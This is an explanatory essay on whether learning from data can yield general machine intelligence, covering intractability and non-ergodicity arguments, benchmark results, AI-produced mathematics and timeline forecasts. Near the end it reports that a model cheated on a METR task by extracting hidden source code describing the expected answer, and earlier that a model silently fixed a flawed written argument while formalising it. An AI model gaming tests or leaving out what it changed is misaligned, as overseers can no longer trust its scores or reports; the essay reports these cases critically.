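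Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that the problem is intractable, which means that no method can solve it in a time that grows only as a power of n, the length of the input. When n is 100, a method that takes n² steps needs 10,000, while one that takes 2^n steps needs about 10^30.

The proof works by reduction, which means showing that a fast solution to one problem would give a fast solution to another that is already known to be hard. The other problem is Perfect-vs-Chance. Someone receives samples of n-bit strings, each with a label of 0 or 1, and a promise that one of two things is true:

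- **Perfect:** a fast program of at most k bits gets every label right.
- **Chance:** no program of at most k bits, fast or slow, is right more than negligibly over half the time.

She must say which it is. The two cases could hardly be further apart, but van Rooij and colleagues cite a 2022 proof by the computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara that telling them apart is intractable. Now suppose that Dr. Ingenia has a fast learning method. Anyone could use it to solve Perfect-vs-Chance:

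1. Give the method the labelled samples, treating the strings as situations and the labels as behaviours, and set K equal to k.
2. Test the program it returns on fresh samples.
3. Repeat both steps many times and keep the best program.
4. Answer "perfect" if that program clearly beats chance, and "chance" if it doesn't.

In the perfect case a good program exists, so the method will eventually return one that beats chance, whereas in the chance case there is no such program to return. When n is 100, the test might have to distinguish a program that is right 51% of the time from one that is right 50.1% of the time, and about a hundred thousand fresh samples would usually be enough. Every step is fast, so a fast learning method would make Perfect-vs-Chance easy. Because Perfect-vs-Chance is hard, no such method can exist.

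Like most intractability results, this one is conditional. Guerzhoy (2026) points out in *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism* that such arguments rely on assumptions like P ≠ NP, which means roughly that some problems whose answers can be checked quickly can't be solved quickly. Most computer scientists believe P ≠ NP, but nobody has proved it.

Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that any system people build in the next few decades will be a "decoy", impressive in casual use but "wrong in exponentially many situations". They argue that building the mind in pieces wouldn't help, because anyone who could quickly build and join the pieces would have quickly solved the whole problem. They also say that their result refutes the claim that general intelligence is inevitable and close.

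### Whose data?

Guerzhoy accepts the reduction as mathematics but denies that it is about human behaviour. The proof starts with a method that learns from samples of what people do, then gives it the data from Perfect-vs-Chance, which could come from almost any source. A method that learns well from human behaviour might learn nothing from those data, and then step 4 would give wrong answers.

The proof works if Dr. Ingenia's method must succeed whatever the source of its data, which is how the paper's appendix defines the problem. It then shows that some functions that are easy to compute are hard to learn from examples, which computer scientists have known since the 1980s. But Dr. Ingenia doesn't need a method that works for every source of data, and a problem that is hard in general can still be easy in particular cases. For example, nobody knows a fast way to solve the travelling salesman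 problem, which is to find the shortest route through any given set of cities. But if all the cities lie along one straight road, the salesman just drives from one end to the other.

A thought experiment leads to the same conclusion. Van Rooij and colleagues assume that some program produces human behaviour. Suppose one program does so in situations of every length. A method that ignored the data and printed that program would then be extremely fast. Nobody knows which program to print, so this doesn't help an engineer, but it means the problem can't be intractable, in the technical sense, for human behaviour alone. It becomes intractable only when a single method has to handle many different sources.

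Guerzhoy also shows that the argument would rule out learning that has already succeeded. The mathematics doesn't depend on the data being about people, so we can replace "human behaviour" with "the correct labels for the photographs in ImageNet", a large collection that researchers use to test image recognition. The same steps would then prove that learning to label those photographs is intractable, yet a convolutional network learned to do it well in 2012.

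Van Rooij and colleagues allow that people may solve the problem when situations are simple, and they could say that ImageNet's photographs are such a case. Their theorem is about what happens as situations become more complex, so success at one size doesn't refute it. This reply doesn't work against another of Guerzhoy's examples, in which a picture's label depends on whether its average brightness is above or below 128, on a scale from 0 to 255. A learner can easily discover this rule from examples, whatever the size of the pictures, but van Rooij and colleagues' argument would imply that this is intractable too.

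Guerzhoy says that van Rooij and her colleagues treat it as a significant restriction that a fast program must be able to generate the data. He replies that this rules out very little. A fast program can label each string with one bit of a cryptographic hash, a scrambled code designed so that nobody can work backwards from it. Such data meet the restriction, and as far as anyone knows no practical learner could predict the labels. Nobody has shown that ordinary human behaviour is this hard to predict.

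One could try to repair the proof by noting that people can follow almost any algorithm, including a cipher. Guerzhoy answers that working memory is small, so people usually write down the steps of long calculations, and a learner that sees those steps has a much easier task. If the data leave out both the steps and the secret key, no learner, human or machine, will predict the coded message, so this failure wouldn't show that a machine lacked general intelligence.

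There is also a problem with van Rooij and colleagues' claim that existing systems fall short even of the theorem's low standard. Someone who picks the next word at random from a vocabulary of 50,000 will be right 0.002% of the time, and language models do thousands of times better. The researchers can again reply that the theorem concerns growth, but then it gives no figure for how complex a situation must be before learning fails, and people only ever face situations of limited complexity.

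Guerzhoy (2026) raises a further objection to the claim that no physical process can produce human-level language in a feasible time. Evolution did produce it, so either the problem is easier than the claim implies or something exponentially unlikely happened on Earth. The observation selection effect leaves the second possibility open, since we could only find ourselves on a planet where it happened, but a theorem that may not apply is a weak reason to believe it.

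The theorem's defenders have since restated it for psychologists in *Combining Psychology With Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which repeats that scaling up machine learning to human-level cognition is intractable and says that the sun will die before anyone creates general intelligence this way. It cites the 2024 proof as established and doesn't address the objection about the source of the data. Its other main argument, that a system can predict behaviour without explaining it, is much stronger. Radboud University's announcement gives the example of tide tables, which people made long before they understood what caused the tides. This is a good reason for psychologists not to treat a language model as a theory of the mind. But it is almost encouraging for anyone trying to build general intelligence, because sailors could use the tables without understanding the tides.

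### Non-ergodic worlds

Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith make the broadest claim, that no machine will ever have general intelligence. The claim appears in their book *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* and in an essay defending the book, *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026). Computers run algorithms, which implement mathematical models. But intelligence, they argue, comes from a complex system, a human organism in its natural and social surroundings, and mathematics can model such systems only partially and for limited purposes. They conclude that no program will reproduce what these systems do.

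The formal part of the argument concerns ergodicity. Suppose a quantity varies randomly over time. We can average it over one very long history, or at a single moment across all possible histories. If the two averages agree, the process is ergodic for that quantity. It is non-ergodic if the average over one history never settles, or if there is a positive probability that it settles on a value different from the average across histories.

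Their example is a gamble from the physicist Ole Peters. In each round, a player flips a fair coin, which multiplies her wealth by 1.5 if she wins and by 0.6 if she loses. The average factor is (1.5 + 0.6)/2 = 1.05, so the average wealth of a large group of players grows by 5% a round. But a player who wins and loses equally often loses about 5% a round, because a win and a loss together multiply her wealth by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9. If everyone starts with $100, the expected wealth after 100 rounds is about $13,150, while a player with 50 wins and 50 losses has 52 cents. A few extremely lucky players account for nearly all of the average.

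Training reduces a network's average error on a sample of data, and a low error there is a reliable guide to later errors only if the later data come from the same distribution. Landgrebe and Smith argue that human life is non-ergodic, so a machine will always meet some situations from outside the distribution it trained on, and good results in training don't guarantee that it will handle them well.

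The gamble doesn't support this step, because a learner that recorded the factors for a few hundred rounds could work out both averages. Landgrebe and Smith anticipate this and say that such a simple example doesn't generalise to real complex systems. But the coin factory shows that their definition is also a problem. Across all the factory's coins, half of the tosses are heads. A single coin, tossed forever, gives a share of heads equal to its own θ, which is almost never exactly 1/2. The process is therefore non-ergodic by their definition, yet Laplace's rule predicts it as well as any method could, and small networks learn to predict it almost as well.

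A process can be non-ergodic without a change of distribution, as in the factory, where new coins come from the same machines as the old ones. The distribution can also change without non-ergodicity, as when an engineer trains a network on daytime photographs and then uses it at night, since day and night alternate regularly. The harm to a learner comes from the change of distribution, and its size depends on what has changed and what the learner can still use. The lack of a guarantee also doesn't prove that a learner will fail, just as it doesn't prove that people will fail to cope with next year's surprises.

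### Must the machine model a person?

Landgrebe and Smith's other main claim is that nobody can obtain an adequate model of human intelligence. They answer the argument from computable physics by saying that nobody will ever have the equations and starting conditions needed to compute a brain's behaviour, because a brain contains roughly 10^26 interacting particles and constantly exchanges energy and information with its surroundings. They are materialists, and they don't say that the behaviour would be uncomputable if somebody had those equations and conditions. They add that even an exact simulation of a brain would reproduce only one possible history and couldn't forecast an open world. But to be intelligent, a simulated person would have to respond to the world about as well as the original did, not forecast it.

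Mathematicians have proved that a large enough network can approximate any continuous function on a bounded range of inputs. Landgrebe and Smith rightly point out that this shows only that suitable parameters exist, and gives no reason to think that training on a finite amount of data will find them. Some enthusiasts are therefore wrong to treat the theorem as proof that a network can learn to think.

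William Rapaport, a computer scientist at Smith's university, reviewed the first edition of the book in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?* (2023). He separates two meanings of "cannot": nobody currently knows a mathematical method for modelling complex systems, or no such method could exist. He finds that Landgrebe and Smith assert the second but give evidence only for the first, with phrases such as "any known type of mathematical model". They compare their result to Turing's proof that no general test can tell whether a program will stop, but they don't derive a contradiction from assuming the opposite, as Turing did. For the claim that no revolution in mathematics will help, they rely on the opinions of two physicists, Richard Feynman and Werner Heisenberg. Rapaport also notes that a textbook they cite on complex systems describes such systems as algorithmic.

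The 2026 essay doesn't close this gap. It claims that its thesis covers every machine anyone will ever build, but the argument depends on models being unobtainable in practice. In the closing pages, the authors write that they do not think the human mind can create the mathematics required. This prediction about mathematicians might be correct, but it hasn't been proved.

Rapaport's more important objection is that a machine may not need the model at all. He distinguishes emulating an agent, which means doing something the same way the agent does, from simulating the agent, which means getting the same results by any method. A calculator multiplies 83 by 97 and gets 8,051 without copying what happens in a pupil's head. General intelligence means being able to solve the problems that people can solve, and that definition doesn't require a copy of the human nervous system.

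The same goes for modelling the surroundings. The air in a heated room is turbulent, and turbulence is one of Landgrebe and Smith's own examples of a complex system that mathematics can't handle. A thermostat keeps the room at 20°C anyway, by measuring the temperature and switching the heating on or off. It doesn't need to predict where the air will go, because it corrects temperature errors as they appear. A thermostat isn't intelligent, but it acts successfully on a complex system with a very crude model.

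Landgrebe and Smith can answer that intelligent action in an open world needs far more than a crude model. The question is how much more, and Rapaport thinks they set the standard too high. They want driverless cars to have the sort of reliability that a mathematical proof provides, which human drivers don't offer. A useful driverless car would need to have fewer serious accidents than people do, even if some of its accidents were of a new kind. They also say that a machine with an inadequate model of language would, for example, misunderstand a pun or give a routine reply to someone in an emergency, but people make both mistakes.

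If nobody can model a complex world adequately, then human brains don't contain an adequate model of it either. Landgrebe and Smith accept that brains cope, and they define intelligence as this ability to respond suitably to non-ergodic processes without preparation. So at least one kind of physical system gets by with partial knowledge. To show that computers can't, they would need to explain why every program that works with partial knowledge must do worse than a brain. Their premise that algorithms implement models doesn't explain this, because those models could be as partial as ours.

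Landgrebe and Smith's argument leads them to predict that tests with constantly renewed problems, kept out of the training data, will show that machines can't cope with sequences they weren't trained on. Taken literally, this is already false, since the small transformer that learned to eliminate used outputs did so for secret codes it had never seen. A weaker version, that systems get much worse as problems become less like their training data, could still be true. Landgrebe and Smith concede that models make measurable progress on tests of this kind, and that flaws in the popular benchmarks don't show that machines lack the ability.

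### What a proof would need

Guerzhoy's 2026 paper sorts sceptical arguments by the limit they appeal to. A task might be impossible for any computer, possible but too slow, or beyond what a given network can represent. He finds that a surprising number of the arguments, including several that sound more fundamental, rest on the claim that a program with the ability exists, but no feasible amount of data would teach that ability to a language model.

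To prove that learning from data cannot produce general intelligence, someone would need a mathematical description of the relevant human abilities, precise enough to show that no learner could acquire them with a feasible amount of data and computation. Nobody has such a description. It would have to include the regularities that distinguish human behaviour from an arbitrary data source, such as the grammar of languages and the rules of games, and a learner with a suitable bias could use those same regularities.

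Nobody has proved that learning will succeed either, and such a proof would need much the same description. Guerzhoy says he hasn't shown that human behaviour is learnable, and he adds that people may never find a good enough inductive bias. He also agrees with van Rooij and colleagues that nobody has proved general intelligence is inevitable. He thinks that if a system with human-level language ever appears, it will probably appear before anyone can prove it is possible.

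## What have systems built without such a theory achieved?

Nobody has proved whether learning from data can produce general intelligence, so it matters what systems built this way can do. The strongest of them came from better training, without a theory of inference. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's announcement of its September 2026 model, attributes the model's abilities to work on pre-training (mostly next-word prediction), reinforcement learning and alignment.

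Deutsch, Larson and Thomas doubt that machines built without a complete theory of inference can come up with anything new. Much of what these machines do well is poor evidence against arguments that the theory must come first, because people had already done it and accounts of it may have been in the training data. The useful tests are those whose answers could not have been in the training data and those that require the model to form its own hypotheses.

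### Games without instructions

In 2019 the researcher François Chollet published ARC, a set of puzzles meant to measure how well a system learns something unfamiliar. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver has to guess the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, such as "fill every closed shape with yellow", and apply it to a new grid. A few examples never determine the rule completely, so each puzzle requires the solver to find a hypothesis. The best models now solve about 98% of the puzzles.

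ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, uses turn-based games without instructions. A player has to work out what the controls do and what counts as winning, and plan how to win. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the tests, reports in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* that people can solve every game. The score depends on how far a player gets and how few actions she uses. ARC Prize tested the games on about 500 members of the public. The human baseline for each level is the median number of actions among those who finished it.

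When the games came out, the best model scored 0.50%. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2% in July, and GPT-6 Astra reached 62.7% in September. But the most widely shared figure was 99.9%, which Astra scored with a different harness, the software that carries information between the model and the game. ARC Prize's standard harness works the same way for every company's models and carries forward only the notes a model saves. The other harness, the Provider Adapter, also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between turns and condenses long conversations, using features that OpenAI designed.

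Those features make a large difference by themselves. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes their effect on an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol. In one game, no leading model had passed the first level with the official harness, but Sol finished all six levels with OpenAI's. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* explains that many reports, including its own, compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8% from the standard harness. With the adapter, Astra scored 96.7% even with its reasoning effort set to "none".

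So 62.7% is the figure to compare with earlier models. The standard harness may be too strict for comparing models with people, since a person doesn't forget her reasoning after every move in a game. Neither harness gives the model the rules of a game.

How Astra played is more informative than its exact score. It recorded each game's objects and rules in a shorthand it had made up, writing, for example, "extend8 to3; retract10 to2" for a sequence of planned changes. With the adapter, it used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, although ARC Prize had expected models to need much more exploration than people. In another set-up, where Astra could run its own code, it wrote a maze solver for a game with guards, added rules for combat and moving patrols, and checked its predictions against what happened. Gelman and Shalizi say good statisticians work in much the same way,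 by proposing a model and testing it.

ARC Prize doesn't claim that Astra has general intelligence, which it defines as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. The games have fixed rules, no element of chance and definite goals. Anyone can play the public ones, so a developer could train a model on many similar games, which would make the hidden games more familiar to the model than they seem.

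### Leaked answers and faulty tests

Landgrebe and Smith argue that test scores are weak evidence of general ability, and for some tests they have a good case. SWE-bench Verified, long a standard programming test, asks models to fix real problems in public software projects. Top models were scoring near 80% when OpenAI stopped reporting results on it in February 2026. Landgrebe and Smith describe the audit behind that decision, in which OpenAI examined 138 problems that a strong model had often failed and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them, including tests that rejected correct programs. Models from several companies could also reproduce some of the official solutions from memory, a strong sign that they had been trained on those solutions.

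Tests that reject correct programs understate a model's ability, while leaked solutions overstate it. SWE-bench Pro, a later test, uses some private code to limit leaks. Leading models scored about 23% on it at its release, when comparable models scored above 70% on the older test. Landgrebe and Smith acknowledge that the newer tasks are also longer and harder, so leaks can't account for the whole difference. They also cite evidence that when researchers removed a wrong answer from a multiple-choice question, some commercial models could guess the missing answer, which is hard to explain unless the models had seen the questions.

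FrontierMath is a set of difficult mathematics problems that the research institute Epoch AI keeps mostly unpublished. On Tier 4, the hardest level, the best score was about 5% in July 2025, and OpenAI has since reported 98% for Astra. Between those two results, Epoch corrected the set after finding errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems. Epoch AI's *Open Problems* discloses that OpenAI funded the creation of the original problems, which is a reason to want further evidence. Even a perfect score would show great skill but not the ability to discover something nobody knows, because the problem writers already knew the answers.

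### Erdős's open problems

A system can't have seen the solution to a problem that no one has solved. The Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős posed many hundreds of problems, which Thomas Bloom of the University of Manchester has catalogued. Claims to have solved them need checking, as an early example shows. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), an OpenAI executive announced in October 2025 that GPT-5 had solved ten unsolved Erdős problems. Bloom replied that the model had found solutions in existing papers that he hadn't known about.

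Adamczewski and Bloom (2026) set up a fairer test in *FrontierMath Erdős*. Bloom picked 68 conjectures that were open in August 2026 and important enough that a human's solution would deserve a paper in a high-level journal. Each model had one attempt at each conjecture, with at most $300 of computation, 72 hours of working time, and no internet access or human help. To succeed, it had to prove or disprove the conjecture in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. GPT-6 Astra resolved two of the 68, and the other four models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5.1, resolved none.

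The design addresses several complaints by the mathematician Terence Tao that companies announce their successes but not their failures, and often leave out the cost and the amount of human guidance. The run cost roughly $20,000, or about $10,000 per solution. Across all attempts, including later ones with larger budgets, Astra resolved five of the conjectures at a total cost of over $220,000.

One of the five goes back to 1931, when Erdős was 18. The 16 subsets of the numbers 1, 2, 4 and 8, including the empty one, all have different totals. The same is true of 3, 5, 6 and 7, although the largest of these is only 7. The problem is to find how small the largest of n such numbers can be. Repeated doubling makes it 50% of 2^n, and mathematicians had found ways to reduce it to about 22%. Erdős conjectured that it could never fall below some fixed fraction of 2^n. Astra disproved this by showing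 that for any fraction, however small, some large enough set has a largest number below that fraction of 2^n.

In another case, Erdős and two colleagues suspected that a certain kind of infinite network exists, and Astra proved that it doesn't. All six of its attempts succeeded, using what seem on first inspection to be three different arguments. If it had been reproducing a stored proof, it would probably have given the same one each time.

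The proofs may not contain important new ideas. Adamczewski and Bloom point out that solutions to open problems often combine known techniques, and that experts can take a long time to tell a significant idea from a repackaged one. They also say the test may underestimate the models, because a model can find a correct argument and then fail to write it in Lean. In an extreme case described in Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), an 18-page proof became 1.2 million lines of Lean code, mainly because it relied on a deep result that nobody had yet written in Lean.

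In the second round of First Proof, mathematicians supplied ten problems from their own research that they had solved but not published. Thirty experts reviewed 39 attempted proofs from four AI systems. They gave at least one passing grade on seven of the ten problems.

Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that 17 of Bloom's 68 conjectures had solutions by 29 October. Many of the solutions came from a single release by OpenAI.

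### Navier–Stokes and the 722 manuscripts

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. On 8 September 2026 OpenAI announced a proof that a smooth three-dimensional flow obeying them can break down in a finite time. Whether this can happen is the subject of one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, each worth $1 million. Toyo Keizai's *研究活動はAIに奪われるのか､それとも加速するのか* reports that about 10,000 agents worked on the problem simultaneously for about 88 hours. OpenAI published a written proof and a Lean version, which passed the computer check.

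A Lean proof is strong evidence for a theorem, but it may not support the written proof that comes with it. For example, in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) asked Astra to translate into Lean an argument that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The argument used the factorisation (x − 1)(x + 1)² instead of the correct one, (x − 1)²(x + 1). Astra corrected the mistake without mentioning it and produced a valid Lean proof, even though the written argument was still wrong.

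Bastounis and colleagues also found mismatches in OpenAI's work. At one step, the written proof bounds a quantity using four extra derivatives, while the Lean version needs five and so proves something weaker. They don't claim that the written proof is wrong. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, Anders Hansen, one of the three, thinks the Lean code does contain a solution, and OpenAI says its models may have found two distinct proofs.

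Another dispute is about where the ideas came from. Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, mathematicians who had been working on the problem, allege that OpenAI had access to their data and used their ideas. OpenAI denies this. If the mathematicians are right, even a correct proof could be weak evidence that a machine came up with the crucial ideas.

On 6 October OpenAI released 722 manuscripts from an unreleased model, in 372 groups of related results. International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that the company had given the model roughly 4,000 problems and published the results it judged significant. About 42% of the main results have a Lean proof, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026).

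Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that OpenAI withdrew the three papers because one had a sign error and the other two depended on that paper. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. He worries most about the papers without a Lean proof, which are the majority. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University called some of the texts AI slop, while Michael Douglas of Harvard said the release began a new era for mathematics.

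If OpenAI's account is right, people did little of the work on each result. A spokesperson said that nearly every result came from one agent given one instruction, although some needed several attempts. But OpenAI didn't publish the instructions, so outsiders can't check them for hints. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* mentions exceptions to the usual procedure. For example, people edited the write-up of a result about the Riemann zeta function to make it more readable.

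On 26 October, OpenAI claimed three more major results, including a disproof of the exponential time hypothesis. The hypothesis concerns problems such as 3-SAT, in which a solver must choose yes or no for each of many variables so that every condition on a list holds. It implies that the time needed for the hardest cases grows exponentially with the number of variables. Inc. Russia reports that two of the people who proposed the hypothesis in 1999 are among the three experts checking the disproof, and that OpenAI has published a Lean version. A correct disproof would overturn something most experts believed, but it wouldn't show that P = NP, so it wouldn't by itself remove the kind of assumption the Ingenia theorem relies on.

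The second result extends the Kakeya conjecture, about shapes that contain a line segment in every direction, to any number of dimensions. The third concerns Yang–Mills theory in physics. OpenAI is withholding the 1,147-page proof while a committee of five physicists examines it, so outsiders can't yet give the claim much weight.

Mathematicians outside the companies are also using these models. Epoch AI's *AI in math* reports that the share of new mathematics preprints acknowledging AI use rose from 4% in April 2026 to 25% in August. In 6%, the mathematicians credited AI with a substantial research contribution.

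### Research without a proof checker

Mathematicians can use Lean to check proofs automatically, but most other researchers have no equivalent tool. Suppose a model helps to discover an enzyme after reading the notes of biologists who have studied it for years. Experiments could show what the enzyme does, but not how much the model contributed to the discovery.

Researchers sometimes have one language model judge another's answers. Landgrebe and Smith cite findings that such judges favour longer answers, and that citations and formatting can sway them whether or not an answer is correct. The website Chatbot Arena instead has people choose the better of two anonymous answers, but some companies privately tested many versions of a model there and published only the best version's result.

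Deutsch's objection about judges is therefore stronger here than in mathematics. A program can easily check whether an experiment's code runs, but it is much harder to check whether the experiment answers the question or whether the answer is worth having.

### Which predictions have failed

Engineers have built machines that form hypotheses about unfamiliar games and settle open problems in mathematics, and they did so without a complete theory of either ability. Any argument that these achievements required such a theory is therefore wrong. The same methods may still not produce general intelligence, which covers far more than games and proofs.

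The games and the Erdős proofs are further counterexamples to the literal version of Landgrebe and Smith's prediction about sequences outside the training data. However, Landgrebe and Smith distinguish complex systems from "logic systems", whose behaviour explicit equations can capture. Games with fixed rules and formal mathematics seem to be logic systems, so success there does not refute their claim about open-ended human life. The word "decoy", which van Rooij and colleagues use for systems like these, does not fit a Lean proof well, because a proof that passes the check is valid however the system found it.

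Larson's claim that learning from examples can't replace abduction is harder to defend. A player who guesses a game's hidden rule from a few moves is proposing a hypothesis to explain what she saw. Larson could answer that a small game allows few plausible rules, whereas almost anything the resident knows might help explain her wet street. That difference is real, but it is one of degree, and he would need a further reason to think more training can't reduce it.

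Thomas's account of borrowed intelligence implies that a model won't produce new explanatory knowledge unless a person steers it or selects its best work. Nobody steered Astra during the Erdős test, and a proof checker, rather than a person, selected its work. Thomas could object that a proof isn't always an explanation. But Astra's answer to the 1931 question contained enough of an idea for Bloom to restate it in terms of lattices, which he thought was a more natural way to understand it.

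This evidence weakens Deutsch's position least, because most of it is about solving problems and he cares about choosing them. Bloom chose the Erdős conjectures, and ARC Prize designed the games. Adamczewski and Bloom say their test measures the ability to solve problems, not to find them. They quote the mathematician Daniel Litt, who says discovering the statements of crucial lemmas is often much harder than proving them. The two abilities overlap, since a model that writes a long proof must find some lemmas of its own.

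In August, OpenAI announced ten earlier results from Astra. According to OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, people helped prepare the manuscripts and Lean proofs, but AI generated the mathematical arguments. Choosing the question can take most of the effort, however, and knowing that a problem is within reach is a useful hint. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, quotes a report that two older models, Sol and Fable, could prove one of the results once people asked them to.

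According to Infobae, several mathematicians suggested to Scientific American that the model had posed some of the questions in the 722 manuscripts itself. They said some questions were so specific, or so contrary to expert opinion, that they doubted anyone at OpenAI had thought of them. OpenAI didn't answer the magazine's question about this. If the mathematicians are right, Deutsch would still want to know whether the model had reasons for choosing those questions, since it might simply have tried thousands of variations on published ones.

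We also don't know how much of the work people had done in advance. In the Erdős test, Astra could consult 476,000 mathematics papers, in addition to what it had learned in training. Toyo Keizai cites an analysis in which one Kyoto mathematician, Osamu Fujino, accounts for 120 citations across 37 of OpenAI's manuscripts. Human mathematicians also build on earlier work, but a system that succeeds by recombining a vast literature may do much worse in a field where the necessary ideas have not been published. Hassabis's proposed test would help to distinguish recombining published ideas from developing new ones, because the model's training data would stop in 1911, before the theory of general relativity was finished.

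## What do these disputes imply about when it could be built?

Criticism of Bayesianism could affect the expected date of general machine intelligence in two ways. It may show that builders lack an idea they need, so that the date depends on when somebody has it and should be expected later. It may also undermine the forecasts, because forecasters state their expectations as probabilities and some calculate them with Bayes' rule. That would only be a reason to be less sure of any date, early or late.

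### What a missing idea does to a forecast

Suppose a forecaster thinks that people have a 60% chance of building a generally intelligent machine by some year if they need no breakthrough, and a 5% chance if they need one. These numbers are invented. If her credence that no breakthrough is needed is 80%, her forecast is:

0.8 × 60% + 0.2 × 5% = 49%

If that credence is 50%, the forecast falls to 32.5%. Two people who agree about chips, money and the pace of engineering can therefore still differ by 16.5 percentage points, only because they disagree about whether an idea is missing.

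Someone who finds Deutsch's argument plausible but not conclusive should therefore move her estimate later without ruling out an early date. Even if she agreed with him completely, she would still give an early date a 5% chance, because a breakthrough could come soon.

The calculation also works in reverse. If the year arrives and nobody has built the machine, the forecaster who started with 80% credence that no breakthrough is needed should lower it to about 63%. The drop is fairly small for such a long wait because she had allowed a 40% chance of failure even if no breakthrough was needed.

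### Extending a trend

Most people who expect general intelligence soon think that no breakthrough is needed, or that ordinary research will supply whatever is missing. Many of them extend a trend that METR, a nonprofit organisation that tests AI models, has measured since 2025. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method:

1. Skilled people do more than a hundred tasks, mostly in programming, machine learning and computer security. METR records how long each task takes them, or estimates it.
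2. A model attempts each task six times.
3. METR fits a curve that gives the model's chance of success at each task length. The length at which the chance is 50% is the model's time horizon.

GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

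METR earlier estimated that horizons doubled every seven months. By April 2026, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026), in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, put the doubling time at 4 to 4.5 months. Going from a 16-hour horizon to 2,048 hours, about a year of full-time work, takes seven doublings. That is 28 months if horizons double every four months, and 49 months if they double every seven.

*METR Time Horizons*, a post from early 2026, puts the growth at about tenfold a year and gives a median estimate of three years until general intelligence. Its author expected the growth to slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning made up a large share of computing spending and companies could no longer increase that share as quickly.

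The measurements are becoming less reliable. METR warns that its tasks can't properly measure time horizons above 16 hours. METR (2026) also reported that its result for GPT-5.6 Sol depended heavily on how it treated the model's cheating. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

A system could also have a long horizon without being generally intelligent. METR's tasks come with clear instructions and automatic scoring, and the people whose times it records are new to the project. Anyone who extends the trend has to decide how long a horizon would be enough. Kokotajlo and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project forecast the arrival of an "automated coder", an AI so useful that the company using it would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for programming. In April, Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the horizon this requires,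 at 80% reliability, from three years to one. If the horizon doubles every four months, that change alone brings the forecast date forward by about six months.

By August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) had come to see this as a serious weakness. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, they wrote that it was unclear which horizon corresponds to an automated coder, or whether any finite one does. They preferred to extend the trend in how much AI speeds up programmers at AI companies.

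### The forecasts for 2027

In November 2026 the same group moved its dates much closer, mainly because of a METR investigation at Anthropic. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR spent eleven weeks examining the company's internal data and interviewing staff. METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models at well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. It attributed perhaps 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI in research, but said that figure was very uncertain.

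Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, infer from this that AI is speeding up progress by a factor of about 1.7. They now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, unless people deliberately slow development. Roughly, this means that a company would do better with only AI researchers than with the world's best human researchers and no AI. They give a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. That milestone requires AI to beat top experts at virtually everything, so it is stricter than general intelligence as usually defined.

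Their simpler methods each extend one trend and give dates between July 2027 and mid-2028. None requires anyone to describe the ideas that researchers will have along the way. If a breakthrough is necessary, automated researchers might also find it. In the invented example, someone who thinks there is a 50% chance that a breakthrough is necessary would raise their forecast from 32.5% to 45% if the chance of success in that case rose from 5% to 30%. Deutsch would object that a machine able to find such an idea must already be able to create explanations.

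Outsiders can't check much of the evidence behind the new dates. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR also warned that its index, which covers tasks that are easy to check, may exaggerate the improvement. METR saw no major obstacle to further progress in the next twelve months, but had little confidence in that conclusion.

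In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger thezvi puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. He would be surprised, but not shocked, if nobody had come close by the end of 2028, even without a slowdown. He notes that small differences in acceleration can produce very different dates.

Ramez Naam, a technology writer, thinks the trend misrepresents AI's ability to do real work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, he uses records OpenAI and Google have published of their own internal work. Models succeeded 80% of the time only on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after his adjustments, and nine minutes at Google. Estimates based on METR's tests were 33 and 41 times as long. A constant gap of that size would delay the forecasts by only five or six doublings, or about two years at four months each. But Naam finds that the gap has been growing,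 because the horizon for OpenAI's real work rose much more slowly from June to October than the forecasts implied. He also cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who think increased spending and other inputs explain much of Anthropic's acceleration. METR, by contrast, was confident that faster growth in computation didn't explain it.

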